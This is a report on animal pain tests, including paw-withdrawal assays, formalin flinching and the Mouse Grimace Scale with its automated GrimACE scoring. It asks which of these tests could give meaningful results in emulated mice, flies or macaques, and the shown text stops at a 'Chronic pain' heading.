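# Animal pain indicators and whether they work in emulated animals

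## Pain tests and emulated animals: the background

A pain indicator is an observable sign from which people infer that an animal is in pain. Veterinarians, welfare scientists and drug developers use many of them, such as jerking a paw away from heat, tightening the face, limping, failing to build a nest or having a raised stress hormone. Researchers developed these indicators on living animals, which have skin, muscles and a cage to live in. An emulated animal is a computer model meant to reproduce how a particular animal nervous system works, cell by cell, and it may or may not have a simulated body and a virtual environment. Anyone who wants to know whether such a model could be in pain will probably start with the animal tests, but many of those tests give no result, or a misleading one, unless the model includes particular parts of the animal.

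### Pain and nociception

The standard definition of pain comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main professional body in the field. In 2020, IASP defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". IASP said this was the first revision of the definition since 1979.

The definition was revised because the 1979 text covered experiences "described in terms of" tissue damage, which seems to require speech. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) report in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* that the task force first tried "perceived as" instead but dropped it because critics pointed out that it might exclude newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most non-human animals. The philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, who also advised the task force, objected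 that the old wording confused what it is to be in pain with how others can tell. The revised definition deals only with what it is to be in pain. Pain indicators help others judge whether someone is in pain, so they are evidence of pain rather than pain itself.

One of the six notes accompanying the definition says that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or a non-human animal. Another says that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons. This is especially relevant to an emulation, because a researcher can read the activity of every neuron in the model. If a modelled pain fibre fires when it should, that suggests the model is accurate, but it does not settle whether the emulation feels pain.

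An emulated animal also has no tissue to damage, but the definition doesn't exclude it for that reason. The words "or resembling that associated with" already cover people who hurt without any injury that a doctor can find. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner criticize the definition's clinical use because it prescribes a connection between pain and tissue damage while allowing exceptions. The definition still requires an experience, however, and whether a model has any is in dispute.

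Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli, and it can happen without felt pain. *Nociception versus Pain*, a teaching page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a patient under general anaesthesia, whose heart rate and blood pressure may rise in response to the surgeon's knife. It also describes the reverse case, in which a patient with nerve pain after a stroke may have pain without nociception. A test that tracks only nociception can therefore be positive in an animal that feels no pain and negative in one that does.

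### Three groups of tests

Pain tests fall into three groups, according to what the researcher records: evoked responses, signs of ongoing pain, and choices the animal makes.

In an evoked test, the experimenter applies a harmful or irritating stimulus and measures the response. *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents* (Li, Bao and Chen, 2026) reviews the common ones. An experimenter can press calibrated von Frey filaments against a paw to estimate the force at which the animal withdraws it half the time. The hot-plate test, which dates from 1944, times how long a rat on a heated plate takes to lick a paw or cry out. The Hargreaves test aims radiant heat at the sole of a freely moving animal's paw and times the withdrawal. Evoked tests are still the most common kind because the experimenter controls the stimulus and can easily count or time the response. They are also the most exposed to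 the problem above, since a reflex can produce the response without any felt pain.

Ongoing pain is pain that is present without any stimulus from the experimenter, like a backache that lasts all day. Its signs are mostly changes in the animal's normal behaviour. Li and colleagues report that rodents in persistent pain burrow, nest and feed less, and that these behaviours recover when the animals receive an analgesic (a drug that reduces pain). Facial expressions, guarding a limb and licking an old wound are also signs of ongoing pain if the experimenter has not just provoked them. Li and colleagues classify burrowing and nesting as "operant" behaviour, a term psychologists usually reserve for actions an animal learns to perform because of their consequences, but this report counts them as signs of ongoing pain. The boundary between ongoing pain and evoked responses is not sharp. After an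 injection of formalin into the paw, for example, the early response reflects direct activation of nociceptors (the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli). Inflammation and a sensitised nervous system drive the later phase, which Li and colleagues treat as an index of spontaneous pain.

Choice tests offer an animal alternatives and record which one it chooses. A mouse may learn to stay out of a room where something hurt it, give up food to avoid a shock, or take a drug that relieves its pain. These choices require the animal to remember something or weigh one need against another, which a withdrawal reflex cannot do. A model therefore has to reproduce more of the animal's abilities to pass a choice test than to pass a reflex test.

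Researchers use painkillers and physiological measurements across the three groups. They give painkillers to check whether a sign goes away, and they measure heart rate or stress hormones both after a stimulus and during a long illness.

### What counts as an emulated animal

People often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 framework. A simulation matches its target's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it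 will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it is missing.

The phrase "some chosen level" can mean many things. Zanichelli and colleagues grade the inside of a model on seven scales. The scale for wiring runs from random connections to a complete and verified connectome, which is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. The scale for plasticity (lasting changes in connections that result from activity, which a nervous system needs in order to learn) runs from a fixed network to one that grows and prunes its connections. The other scales cover the share of neurons included, cell types, the detail of each neuron, timing, and neuromodulation (chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave). They set a minimum that a model must meet to count as an emulation, but add that meeting it does not show how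 faithful the model is. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. No existing model scores highly on every scale, so for now "emulated animal" describes a goal that models only partly meet.

This report discusses two kinds of emulation. A brain-only emulation has no spinal cord, body or surroundings. An embodied emulation receives input from a simulated body in a virtual environment and acts through that body.

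An emulated animal needs more than a simulated body. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) uses "body model" for a realistic set of jointed parts with mass and contact forces, and "neuromechanical model" for a body model coupled to some model of neural activity. In practice, the neural part is often an artificial network with little resemblance to the animal's own wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a fly model with 67 body segments that walks and flies much as real flies do, but its controller is an artificial network trained to imitate recorded fly movements. Suppose an engineer trained a similar controller on recordings of lame mice. The virtual mouse would limp convincingly, but the limp would show only that the recorded mice were lame. In an emulation, a limp would have to arise from modelled nociceptors and the circuits behind them, so a test for limping could provide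 evidence about the emulation itself.

### How far emulation had come by late 2026

Researchers have been trying to emulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, for longer than any other animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, passed signals from neurons to body but not back. BAAIWorm, which followed in 2024, passed signals in both directions. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it models 136 neurons in fine detail, connects them to a body with 96 muscles, and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical. That is less than half of the worm's neurons, well short of the 90% mark, and the model performs one behaviour.

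In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fruit fly brain with more than 127,400 neurons and over 50 million synapses, enough to count as a whole-brain model. They took the connection strengths from the connectome and fitted only one parameter, a scaling factor for every synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues (Shiu is one of them) report that 91% of the model's 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, were correct. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, it leaves out most neuromodulation, and it had no body. The startup Eon Systems has since claimed to have connected a fly brain model to a virtual body, but it had not released that connection when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a complete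 map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The map includes the nerve cord, which is roughly the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and most pain tests need one.

Emulating a mouse is much further off. Its brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece densely reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with some 120,000 neurons, around 0.2% of the brain by volume. Larger models exist, but their makers have to infer most of the wiring. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the cortex alone, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions, which the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that the mapping alone would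 take about five years and $100 million, which is very optimistic compared with the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate of up to 17 years and several billion dollars. If the mapping takes even about five years, a mouse emulation finished within two would have to be built without a complete connectome.

Nobody has built an emulated macaque, so any statement about pain tests in one is hypothetical. Zanichelli and colleagues list rhesus macaques among the species they could not cover, and the only primate model in Wang-Chen and Ramdya's table replays recorded movements to study the sense of limb position.

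### The chain behind every test

Every pain test relies on six linked parts: a stimulus, a sense organ, a nervous system, a muscle or gland, surroundings, and an observer. In tests of ongoing pain, the stimulus is an injury or illness inside the animal rather than something the experimenter supplies. The table shows these parts for a mouse that lifts its paw from a hot surface. The nerve path is the one UCSF describes.

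| Link | In the living mouse | If the model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | The surface is hot enough to harm skin | The virtual floor has no temperature, so nothing can burn |
| Sense organ | Heat-sensitive nociceptors in the sole of the paw fire | The floor is hot, but no signal enters the nervous system |
| Nervous system | Thin nerve fibres (types Aδ and C) carry the signal to the back of the spinal cord, which relays it to motor neurons at the front; the brain can strengthen or weaken the response | A brain without a spinal cord lacks the withdrawal circuit |
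| Muscle or gland | Leg muscles contract and the paw rises | Motor neurons fire and nothing moves |
| Surroundings | The paw leaves the surface and cools, and the signal fades | The paw rises, but the heat signal carries on as before |
| Observer | Someone times the interval between contact and lift | The paw rises and nobody has a measurement |

A negative result is uninformative if there is a gap near the start of the chain from stimulus to behavior. For example, if a model mouse keeps its paw on a hot plate because it has no nociceptors, the experimenter learns nothing about pain. The Fugaku cortex model has ten million neurons, but it would still fail at the nervous-system link because the circuit for the paw-withdrawal reflex lies mainly in the spinal cord.

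Gaps near the end of the pathway are easier to work around. If the emulation includes the spinal cord but not the leg, a researcher can measure the signal that the motor neurons send to the missing muscle. This is called command readout, which means measuring the signal a nervous system sends to a muscle or gland that is not simulated. It recovers the delay before the first paw lift, but not what the mouse would do next, because the paw never leaves the plate and keeps burning.

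Researchers can also patch a link by hand, though some patches weaken the test more than others. Shiu and colleagues switched on a simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons directly, at 100 pulses a second, instead of simulating sugar on its mouthparts, and watched what the rest of the brain did. An experimenter could drive an emulated mouse's heat nociceptors in the same way. This is a fair substitute for skin if the firing rate matches recordings from a living paw at the same temperature. Otherwise, the experimenter has in effect chosen how strong the response will be. It would be far worse to patch the nervous system itself with a written rule, such as "lift the paw when the temperature exceeds 50 degrees", because the model would then pass every time only because the programmer had written in the response.

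### Four verdicts

Checking a test against the chain leads to one of four verdicts:

- The test works as it stands. The emulation already contains every link that the test relies on, and the links inside the animal follow its biology.
- The test works if a named part is added. Most of the chain is there, and it is possible to say what is missing, such as a spinal cord, a heat-sensing skin or a rule for plasticity.
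- The test works only by command readout. The nervous system produces the response, but the muscle or gland that would show it is not in the model.
- The test is unavailable. The model lacks the thing that the test measures, and no readout or single addition would supply it.

A pain indicator works in an emulated animal if its result, positive or negative, gives information about the emulated nervous system. Even then, a positive result does not show that the animal feels pain, because all six links behind the paw lift can operate in an animal that feels nothing.

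The verdict on a test also depends on the kind of emulation. The paw lift test works as it stands in an embodied mouse emulation with nociceptors, a spinal cord, working legs and a floor that can be hot. Without legs, it works only by command readout. In a brain-only emulation, it works if a spinal cord and its nociceptors are added, but only by command readout until someone also models the leg. The test is unavailable in a virtual mouse driven by a trained controller, even if the mouse lifts its paw quickly.

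## Paw withdrawal: nociceptors and the spinal cord

Li and colleagues report that pressing on an animal's skin until the animal pulls away is the most widely used kind of pain test in animal research. The circuit that produces this response lies mainly in the spinal cord, so anyone who wants to run such a test on an emulated animal has to start by modelling the nerve fibres and the cord, however detailed the emulated brain is.

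### How the four tests work

In the von Frey test, a rat or mouse stands on a wire mesh and the experimenter pushes a thin filament up through it against the sole of a hind paw. Each filament bends at a known force, so a heavier hand does not press much harder on the skin. To find the 50% threshold, the experimenter usually follows an up-down method that Dixon devised and Chaplan and colleagues adapted for rats in 1994. After a withdrawal the experimenter moves to the next weaker filament, and after no withdrawal to the next stronger one. In *Long-lasting reflexive and nonreflexive pain responses in two mouse models*, the series ends four touches after the first withdrawal. A standard formula turns the responses into a threshold:

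50% threshold in grams = 10^(Xf + kδ) / 10,000

Xf is the logarithm of ten times the force, in milligrams, of the last filament used. δ is the average gap between neighbouring filaments on that logarithmic scale, and k is a number from Dixon's table that depends on the pattern of responses.

Suppose a hypothetical rat is tested with the eight filaments used in *Rotigotine Attenuates Mechanical Hypersensitivity in 6-OHDA-Lesioned Rats*, which range from 0.4 to 15 g. The rat ignores the first filament, 2.0 g, and withdraws from the next one up, 3.6 g. This pattern repeats twice more, for six touches in all. Because the responses alternate, the best estimate lies halfway between the two forces on the logarithmic scale, which makes k equal to −0.5. The last filament was 3.6 g, so Xf is the logarithm of 36,000, or 4.556, and δ for this set is 0.225. The threshold is 10^(4.556 − 0.5 × 0.225) /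 10,000, or about 2.8 g. The exact halfway point is closer to 2.7 g, because 2.0 and 3.6 g are slightly further apart on the logarithmic scale than the average adjacent pair. Li and colleagues credit Christensen and colleagues with a refinement that uses the exact filaments and their spacing.

In the rotigotine study, a threshold below 4 g counted as allodynia, a pain-like response to a touch that does not normally hurt, so the invented rat would have it. If a rat ignored even the 15 g filament, its threshold was recorded as 15 g and testing stopped to avoid damaging the paw. A simulated rat with no sensors in its paw would also score 15 g, so its result would look like that of a rat with a healthy paw or one on a strong analgesic.

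The Hargreaves test, which times withdrawal from a beam of heat, can mislead in the same way. *Different neuronal populations mediate inflammatory pain analgesia by exogenous and endogenous opioids* limits the heat exposure of mice to 20 seconds to prevent injury, and a model without heat sensors would reach that limit without withdrawing its paw. Li and colleagues warn that animals learn during hot-plate testing, and that a drug that only slows a rat's movements is hard to tell from one that relieves its pain.

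Dubuisson and Dennis described the fourth test in *The formalin test* (1977). They injected dilute formalin under the skin of a forepaw in rats and cats and rated the animals' behavior. They favored the test because the stimulus is continuous and the animal needs little or no restraint. In *Standardization of the rat paw formalin test for the evaluation of analgesics*, Wheeler-Aceto and Cowan replaced the ratings with the number of flinches and the seconds spent licking or biting the injected paw. Their young rats typically flinched 45 to 50 times and licked for about a minute in the first ten minutes. After a quiet period, the rats flinched 90 to 100 times and licked for about three minutes between minutes 20 and 35.

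Guinea pigs given the same injection had no second peak, and rats weighing 370 to 420 g licked little or not at all. A faithful emulation of a guinea pig should therefore have no second peak either. A modeller needs recordings from animals of the same species and age to judge whether an emulation responds correctly.

All four tests measure an animal's sensitivity better than they show whether it is in pain. Li and colleagues cite clinical evidence that evoked tests alone cannot reliably distinguish painful from painless nerve damage in people. They also report that anxiety can distort the results of the heat tests.

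### From the skin to the cord

Two kinds of nerve fibre carry the signal from the paw. Aδ fibres have a thin insulating sheath and conduct faster than C fibres, which have none. Both have their cell bodies in the dorsal root ganglia, clusters of cells just outside the spinal cord. They end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the cord's grey matter. Neurons within the cord link the dorsal horn to the motor neurons, and projection neurons send a separate signal up to the brain.

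*A comparison of the flexion reflex in decerebrate vs. spinal cats* (Yuhas, 1991) describes two components of the resulting movement, an early one thought to come from Aδ fibres and a late one thought to come from C fibres. According to Li and colleagues, researchers can detect both in an anaesthetised animal by recording the electrical activity of its muscles. This recording is close to a command readout in a living animal. Because the animal is anaesthetised, it also shows that the reflex can occur while the animal is, as far as anyone can tell, unconscious.

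The slow C fibres are too thin for researchers to record their membrane voltage directly, so Tigerholm, Petersson and colleagues (2014) built a fairly detailed mathematical model of a human one in *Modeling activity-dependent changes of axonal spike conduction in primary afferent C-nociceptors*. Signals travelled along the model at 0.69 metres per second, in line with recordings from people.

The modelled fibre also conducted electrical pulses more slowly with use, as real C fibres do. Each pulse lets sodium into the fibre, and the buildup weakens the current that drives the next pulse. Tigerholm and colleagues suggest that this may limit long bursts of firing. Such a limit would matter most in the formalin test, where the fibres may stay active for an hour. *Modelling the memory of unmyelinated axons* presents a newer model that also addresses how more stimulation can speed up a fibre that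 has already slowed a great deal.

These details make it hard to build an emulation from a connectome alone. *Reverse-engineered models reveal differential membrane properties of autonomic and cutaneous unmyelinated fibers* raised and lowered each property of a modelled C fibre by 50%. Changing either one type of sodium channel, NaV1.8, or the electrical resistance inside the fibre shifted the conduction speed by more than 10%, and a connectome records neither property. Each fibre also forks inside the dorsal root ganglion. *Spike propagation through the dorsal root ganglia in an unmyelinated sensory neuron* (Sundt, Gamper and Jaffe, 2015) found that whether a pulse gets past the fork depends heavily on the width of the branch leading to the cell body. A model with every connection in the right place could therefore still lose the pain signal before it reached the spinal cord.

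### Gate control

Rubbing a bumped elbow makes it hurt less. In 1965, Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall proposed the gate control theory, in which a circuit in the dorsal horn would explain this kind of effect. The circuit's two inputs are large Aβ fibres, which carry ordinary touch, and small fibres, which carry pain signals. Both excite transmission cells, whose output goes on towards the brain. Inhibitory cells reduce the signal reaching the transmission cells. Touch fibres close the gate by exciting these inhibitory cells, and small fibres open it by suppressing them. Signals descending from the brain can also adjust the gate.

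A simple calculation shows how the circuit behaves. L is the touch input, S is the pain input, I is the activity of the inhibitory cells and T is the output of the transmission cells. Suppose I = 1.5L − 0.5S and T = S + 0.5L − I, and neither I nor T can fall below zero. The weights in these equations and the inputs in the table are invented.

| Situation | L | S | I | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinch | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
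| Pinch and rubbing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Rubbing alone | 10 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Rubbing alone, inhibitory cells lost | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Rubbing halves the output from a pinch and produces none by itself. If the inhibitory cells are lost, rubbing alone produces as much output as pinching and rubbing together did before the loss, which is a simple model of allodynia.

The gate theory is still the usual starting point for computer models, although *A Computational Model for Pain Processing in the Dorsal Horn* describes it as a great simplification of the physiology. Zhang, Janik and colleagues tested the theory in rats by stimulating the spinal cord at 1 to 150 pulses per second while recording from projection neurons. The gate circuit predicted some of the neurons' responses but not the full range. The model in *The Gate Theory of Pain Revisited* (Ropero Peláez and Taniguchi, 2015) leaves out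 the circuit's direct inhibition by pain fibres, and touch still blocks pain signals from the same spot in the model.

### Dorsal horn networks

More recent models include many more kinds of cell. Medlock, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2022, *Multiscale Computer Model of the Spinal Dorsal Horn*) simulated several types of excitatory and inhibitory neuron, each with its characteristic firing pattern, and connected them using anatomists' reports of which types contact which. Nobody had measured the strengths of all these connections, so they adjusted the strengths with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and varies the best candidates, until the projection neurons fired at the rates seen in animals over a range of pressures on the skin. They then weakened inhibition in the model and deleted particular cell types, and the effects agreed with experiments on animals.

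The search also found very different sets of connection strengths that worked equally well. Medlock and colleagues suggest that this could explain why different circuits react differently to the same injury. It also means that a cord model can match every recorded output and still have the wrong connections. Such a model would pass the pressure test it was fitted to, but its response to a drug or a burn could be unlike the animal's. It is a simulation rather than an emulation, as defined earlier, until someone checks its connections against a real cord.

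Other groups have used dorsal horn models to study what goes wrong after injury. *Network model of nociceptive processing in the superficial spinal dorsal horn* (Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models a pathway that lets touch fibres excite projection neurons that normally respond only to harmful stimuli. Inhibition usually keeps this pathway silent, but nerve damage can unmask it, much as in the last row of the table above. *Dual contribution of ASIC1a channels in the spinal processing of pain information* (Chafaï, Delrocq and colleagues, 2023) is about windup, in which the response of cord neurons grows with each repeated stimulus. Two venom peptides that block ASIC1a channels reduced windup in rats, and a computer model helped explain the channels' role. A cord model without windup might respond normally to a single touch but would respond too weakly to a long series of them.

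These networks cannot lift a paw because their output is the firing of projection neurons, which goes to the brain. A withdrawal test would require adding motor neurons and the cells that connect to them.

### What a modeller would have to invent

Dorsal horn models also start partway along the path, with the firing of the incoming fibres. Medlock and colleagues set this firing to match recordings. The network in *Surround Inhibition Mediates Pain Relief by Low Amplitude Spinal Cord Stimulation* receives pulses averaging 2.2 per second for A fibres and 1.5 for C fibres, rates taken from a neuroma (a tangle of damaged nerve). This is reasonable for studying the cord, but simulating a von Frey test also requires a component that converts a 3.6 g force on a patch of skin into firing rates.

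That requires a model of skin. Li and colleagues point out that skin varies greatly across the body, and that the angle of the filament and the area it touches can change the threshold. A game engine that outputs only "contact, 3.6 g" omits the angle, the area and how the skin stretches around the tip. The modeller must then choose a rule for converting force into firing, and the simulated mouse's threshold will depend largely on that rule.

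Heat raises a similar difficulty, because much of the delay in a Hargreaves test is the time the skin takes to warm up. If skin warms like a thick uniform slab under a steady beam, its surface temperature rises with the square root of time, so the time needed to reach a given temperature grows with the square of the rise required. If nociceptors start firing at 43°C, a paw that starts at 33°C must warm by 10 degrees and one that starts at 30°C must warm by 13, so the warmer paw gets there in about 59% of the time. A ten-second delay would shrink to about six seconds without any change in the nervous system. If the modeller guesses the starting temperature, a mouse may therefore seem more sensitive only because its paws were set too warm.

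The formalin test is harder still because it depends on chemistry in damaged tissue. Injured or inflamed tissue releases substances that lower the firing threshold of nociceptors. Li and colleagues list histamine, bradykinin, nerve growth factor, prostaglandins and several immune signals among them. Some of these substances also change the fibres themselves. *Differential Axonal Conduction Patterns of Mechano-Sensitive and Mechano-Insensitive Nociceptors* (Petersson, Obreja and colleagues, 2014) describes C fibres that do not respond to pressure but take on electrical properties like those of pressure-sensitive fibres after exposure to nerve growth factor. An emulation without tissue has no source for these substances. A modeller could schedule a rise in their levels 20 minutes after the injection, but the emulated mouse would then start flinching again on time only because of the schedule.

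### Withdrawal without a forebrain

Experiments on animals with parts of the brain removed or disconnected show how little of the brain these responses need. In a spinal animal, a surgeon has cut the spinal cord, so the part below the cut has no contact with the brain. In a decerebrate animal, the surgeon has removed or disconnected the forebrain, including the cortex, but left the brainstem connected to the cord.

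Wheeler-Aceto and Cowan cut through young rats' spinal cords at mid-back and tested the rats two days later. When they dipped a rat's tail in water at 48 degrees, it curled out of the water after about 2 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds in rats that had only had a skin incision. Yuhas notes that the flexion reflex in general becomes more excitable when the cord is cut, so the brain must normally inhibit it. A short delay could therefore mean that an animal is more sensitive to pain, or that its spinal cord is disconnected from its brain.

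In the formalin test, early flinching fell by 59% after the cut but was still well above the level after an injection of salt water. Late flinching and all licking disappeared. Part of the loss may have come from the surgery, since the rats' hindquarters had little muscle tone, but the quick tail reflex suggests that the cord below the cut was working. The cord alone can evidently make an animal pull away from heat and flinch for a few minutes after an injury, but it cannot direct the animal's mouth to its paw.

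A rat with a brainstem can do more than one with only a spinal cord. Matthies and Franklin reported in 1992 that decerebrate rats still show the formalin response. *Neural mechanisms of pain and opioid analgesia in the formalin test* (1992), a McGill University thesis, describes cuts at a series of levels in the nervous system and concludes that the brainstem can produce the complete behavioural response. The lasting tenderness that follows an injury can also develop without a forebrain. Clifford Woolf found in 1984 that injuring a decerebrate rat's paw made its withdrawal reflex more excitable for a long time.

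Matthies and Franklin also found that morphine did not reduce the formalin response in decerebrate rats, although it does in intact ones. Manning, Morgan and Franklin (1994), in *Morphine analgesia in the formalin test*, injected small doses of morphine into many areas of the rat brain and found evidence that it acts in the forebrain and midbrain in this test. The drug may have failed in the decerebrate rats because some of the places where it works were missing or cut off. An emulation of only the brainstem and spinal cord might flinch and lick at the right times, and simulated morphine might not reduce either response. Both results would match those in decerebrate rats.

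These experiments do not settle whether a decerebrate rat feels pain. If feeling requires a cortex, they show that flinching and licking can occur without pain, but if a brainstem is enough, the rats may have been in pain. Either way, flinching and licking do not show whether an animal has a forebrain or what is happening in it.

### Testing an emulated mouse or macaque

Nobody can run any of the four tests on a brain-only emulation. A researcher could feed the output of a dorsal horn model into the simulated brain and record the brain's response, but that would not measure withdrawal. If the emulation included a spinal cord and nociceptors, researchers could read the withdrawal command in the von Frey and Hargreaves tests, as with the paw lift in the previous section, but the full tests would also need a leg and realistic skin. The formalin test would need tissue chemistry as well. Results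 from an emulated macaque would be harder to check, since Li and colleagues report that the Hargreaves test needs substantial changes before use on non-human primates.

A simulated spinal cord could pass the two withdrawal tests without a brain if it included nociceptors, a dorsal horn and motor neurons. A researcher could apply the same six touches used on the invented rat and calculate the simulation's threshold in grams.

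## Facial expressions of pain in mice and macaques

An animal can pull its paw away using only its spinal cord, but grimacing requires part of the brain. The facial nucleus, a cluster of motor neurons in the brainstem, controls the muscles of facial expression. A brain-only emulation that includes the brainstem could therefore produce the command for a grimace, but not the command to lift a paw.

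### The Mouse Grimace Scale

Dale Langford, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues at McGill University published the Mouse Grimace Scale in 2010. It was the first pain scale based on an animal's face. A scorer looks at a photograph of a mouse and rates five features:

- Orbital tightening: the eyelids narrow or squeeze shut.
- Nose bulge: the skin on the bridge of the nose rounds outwards.
- Cheek bulge: the cheek rounds outwards between the eye and the whiskers.
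- Ear position: the ears move apart and back, and may show vertical ridges.
- Whisker change: the whiskers lie back against the face, stick out forwards or clump together.

Each feature gets 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is moderate or the scorer is unsure, and 2 if it is severe. The photograph's score is the average of these numbers. If a mouse gets 2 for its eyes, 2 for its ears and 1 for each of the other three features, its score is 7/5, or 1.4. If its paw hides the cheek, the scorer averages the other four and gets 6/4, or 1.5. A photograph with more than two hidden features gets no score. Researchers then average over many photographs and usually subtract the mouse's average from before the injury, so a mouse that goes from 0.3 to 1.1 has a difference score of 0.8.

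To develop the scale, Langford's team injected mice in the belly with dilute acetic acid, which makes them writhe. They filmed each mouse for 30 minutes before and after the injection, took still frames and cropped out the body. Seven students with an hour's training then sorted the photographs into "pain" and "no pain" without knowing which were which. They were right 72% of the time on average, and a coder with a year's experience was right 81% of the time. With high-definition video, accuracy rose above 97%. The students also agreed closely on the scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). However, the "pain" frames all came from moments when the mouse was writhing. Accuracy may well be lower for a mouse in pain that is sitting still.

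The team then tried 14 common pain tests. Harmful stimuli that lasted between about 10 minutes and 4 hours were the most likely to produce a grimace. Clipping or heating the tail, which takes a few seconds, produced little or no grimacing. Pain in joints and internal organs produced more grimacing than pain near the surface, and larger doses of an irritant produced higher scores.

In mice with an inflamed paw, acetaminophen cut the grimace score by more than half but had no detectable effect on the withdrawal threshold in the von Frey test. The groups were small (four mice for the grimace score and eight for the withdrawal threshold), but the result suggests that the two tests measure different things.

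If a researcher heats an emulated mouse's tail for five seconds and sees no grimace, the result is uninformative, because a living mouse would probably not have grimaced either. The harmful input has to last at least ten minutes of simulated time, so this test has the same difficulty with tissue chemistry as the formalin test.

### The insula experiment

Langford's team also looked for the parts of the brain that grimacing depends on. They used a toxin to destroy neurons in one of three regions and then gave the mice the acetic acid injection. Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex or the amygdala, both of which earlier work had linked to the unpleasantness of pain, did not change the grimace scores. Mice with damage to the front of the insula, a region of cortex that is active in people during pain with a strong emotional component, grimaced less but writhed as much as undamaged mice.

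The team compared this to pain asymbolia, a condition in which people with insula damage detect pain at normal thresholds but react to it with much less emotion. If the comparison is right, grimacing tracks how bad the pain feels, which a withdrawal reflex cannot do. But the result comes from four mice with damage in the intended area, six controls, and two mice in which the injection missed.

Another possible explanation is that the insula helps to produce facial expressions in general. If so, Langford's mice may have felt just as bad but been less able to show it. NeuWrite San Diego's *I Can See it in Your Face* (2020) describes an experiment in which mice made a pleasure face when they drank sugar water, and a disgust face once researchers had taught them to associate it with sickness. The researchers then stimulated the insula because of its known role in emotion. Langford's team tested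 its mice only on pain, so we can't tell whether they could still make a disgust face.

This experiment would be easy to repeat in an emulation. A researcher could silence the modelled insula, check whether the commands for grimacing weaken while those for writhing stay the same, and then offer the model something disgusting. Results that matched those in living mice would be good evidence that the model's pain circuits are wired correctly, but they would not show that the model feels anything.

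### Other reasons for a high score

Mice that are asleep, grooming or ill share some facial features with mice in pain, such as narrowed eyes, so Langford's team advised scorers to leave out photographs of them. The team also found that restraining a mouse raised its grimace score before anything painful had happened. Anaesthesia is another problem, because many grimace studies compare animals before and after surgery. *From facial expressions to algorithms* (Chiavaccini, Gupta and Chiavaccini, 2024) reports that inhaled anaesthetics can alter the faces of mice, rats and horses for several hours.

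Fear is harder to rule out. When the scale came out, the Danish pain researcher Lars Arendt-Nielsen said in Weaver's *Mice pull pained expressions* that he was not convinced the team had done so. Later work partly supports him. IASP describes an algorithm that identified which emotional event a mouse was going through from its face alone, with more than 90% accuracy, except for active fear, which looked similar to both pain and disgust.

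Mogil told Weaver that he would be very surprised to find a mammal in which no version of the scale worked. Researchers have since made scales for 11 species, according to Chiavaccini and colleagues, but the results are mixed. Piglets, for example, had similar scores after castration whether or not they had received a painkiller, so either the drug did not work or the scale did not measure their pain.

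In an emulation, a researcher can check directly whether the model's brain is in a sleep state, and can leave out the anaesthetic and the restraint. Fear is still a problem, because nobody can reliably tell it from pain in a mouse's neural activity either.

### GrimACE and the human scorers

Scoring photographs by hand is slow, so several groups have automated it. *GrimACE* (Sturman, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that films a mouse for ten minutes in a small dark box, using infrared cameras in front and above. One neural network selects sharp frames in which the mouse faces the camera, a second finds the face, and a third scores the five features. The third network learned from 1,245 images that one expert had scored.

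The team tested the system on 31 mice after a craniotomy (drilling through the skull) to fit a brain implant. Some mice received one dose of meloxicam, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The others received three doses of meloxicam combined with the opioid buprenorphine. Routine checks of posture, coat and movement found nothing wrong with any of the mice, but their grimace scores rose, peaked about four hours after surgery and returned to normal or nearly normal within two days. Eight mice that had no surgery kept low scores throughout.

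The network's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the expert's, and it had never trained on the mouse it was scoring. The human scorers agreed with each other much less. Two trainees who had taken the expert's course gave the same images very different scores from the expert and from each other. In the first group of 15 mice, both trainees found significantly more pain at four hours in the mice on meloxicam alone, but the expert did not. In the second group, one trainee still gave the meloxicam mice raised scores after three days, but the expert and the other trainee did not. A lab's choice between the two drug regimes could have depended on who scored the photographs.

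Each scorer was consistent with their own earlier scores, and Sturman and colleagues suggest that the network could learn to copy any of the scorers. The correlation of 0.87 therefore shows that the network learned how this expert scores, which is useful, but not that the expert was right. Scorers could also see the implants, so they knew which photographs were taken after surgery. Since every mouse had received painkillers, the network was trained on few examples of severe pain and tended to score severe pain too low.

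People scored the eyes and ears consistently, but the nose, cheeks and whiskers less so. For the cheeks, the correlation between the network's scores and the expert's was below 0.5. But the ears may have stayed in a "pain" position because the surgery had moved them, so the eyelids are the best choice for a modeller who has time to build only one part of a mouse's face.

### Chronic pain

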